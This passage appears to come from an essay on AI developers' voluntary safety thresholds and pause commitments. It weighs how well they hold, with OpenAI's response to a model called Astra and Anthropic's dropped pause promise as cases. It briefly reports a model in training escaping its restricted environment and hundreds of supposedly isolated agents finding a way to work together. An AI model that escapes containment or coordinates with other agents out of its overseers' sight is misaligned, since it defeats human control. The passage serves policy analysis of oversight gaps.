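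The commitment probably did some good. OpenAI responded within weeks, far faster than any legislature, and before anyone had used Astra to cause harm. It is hard to say how much the threshold contributed to this response, because the company was also still dealing with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI kept its promise to halt until it had adequate safeguards only if the new ones were adequate, and OpenAI judged that itself. Less than three weeks after the announcement, another model it was training escaped its restricted environment.

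Such a commitment would be more reliable if an outside body ran the tests and the developer stated its full response beforehand. The threshold also has to allow for delay. If abilities double every four months and a developer tests every four months, a model could be twice as capable as the threshold before anyone finds out. A law would make the promise harder to abandon. Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause when keeping it could have hurt the company.

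Even a well-enforced threshold covers only dangers that someone thought to list. OpenAI's framework had thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. None of them covered hundreds of supposedly isolated agents finding a way to work together.
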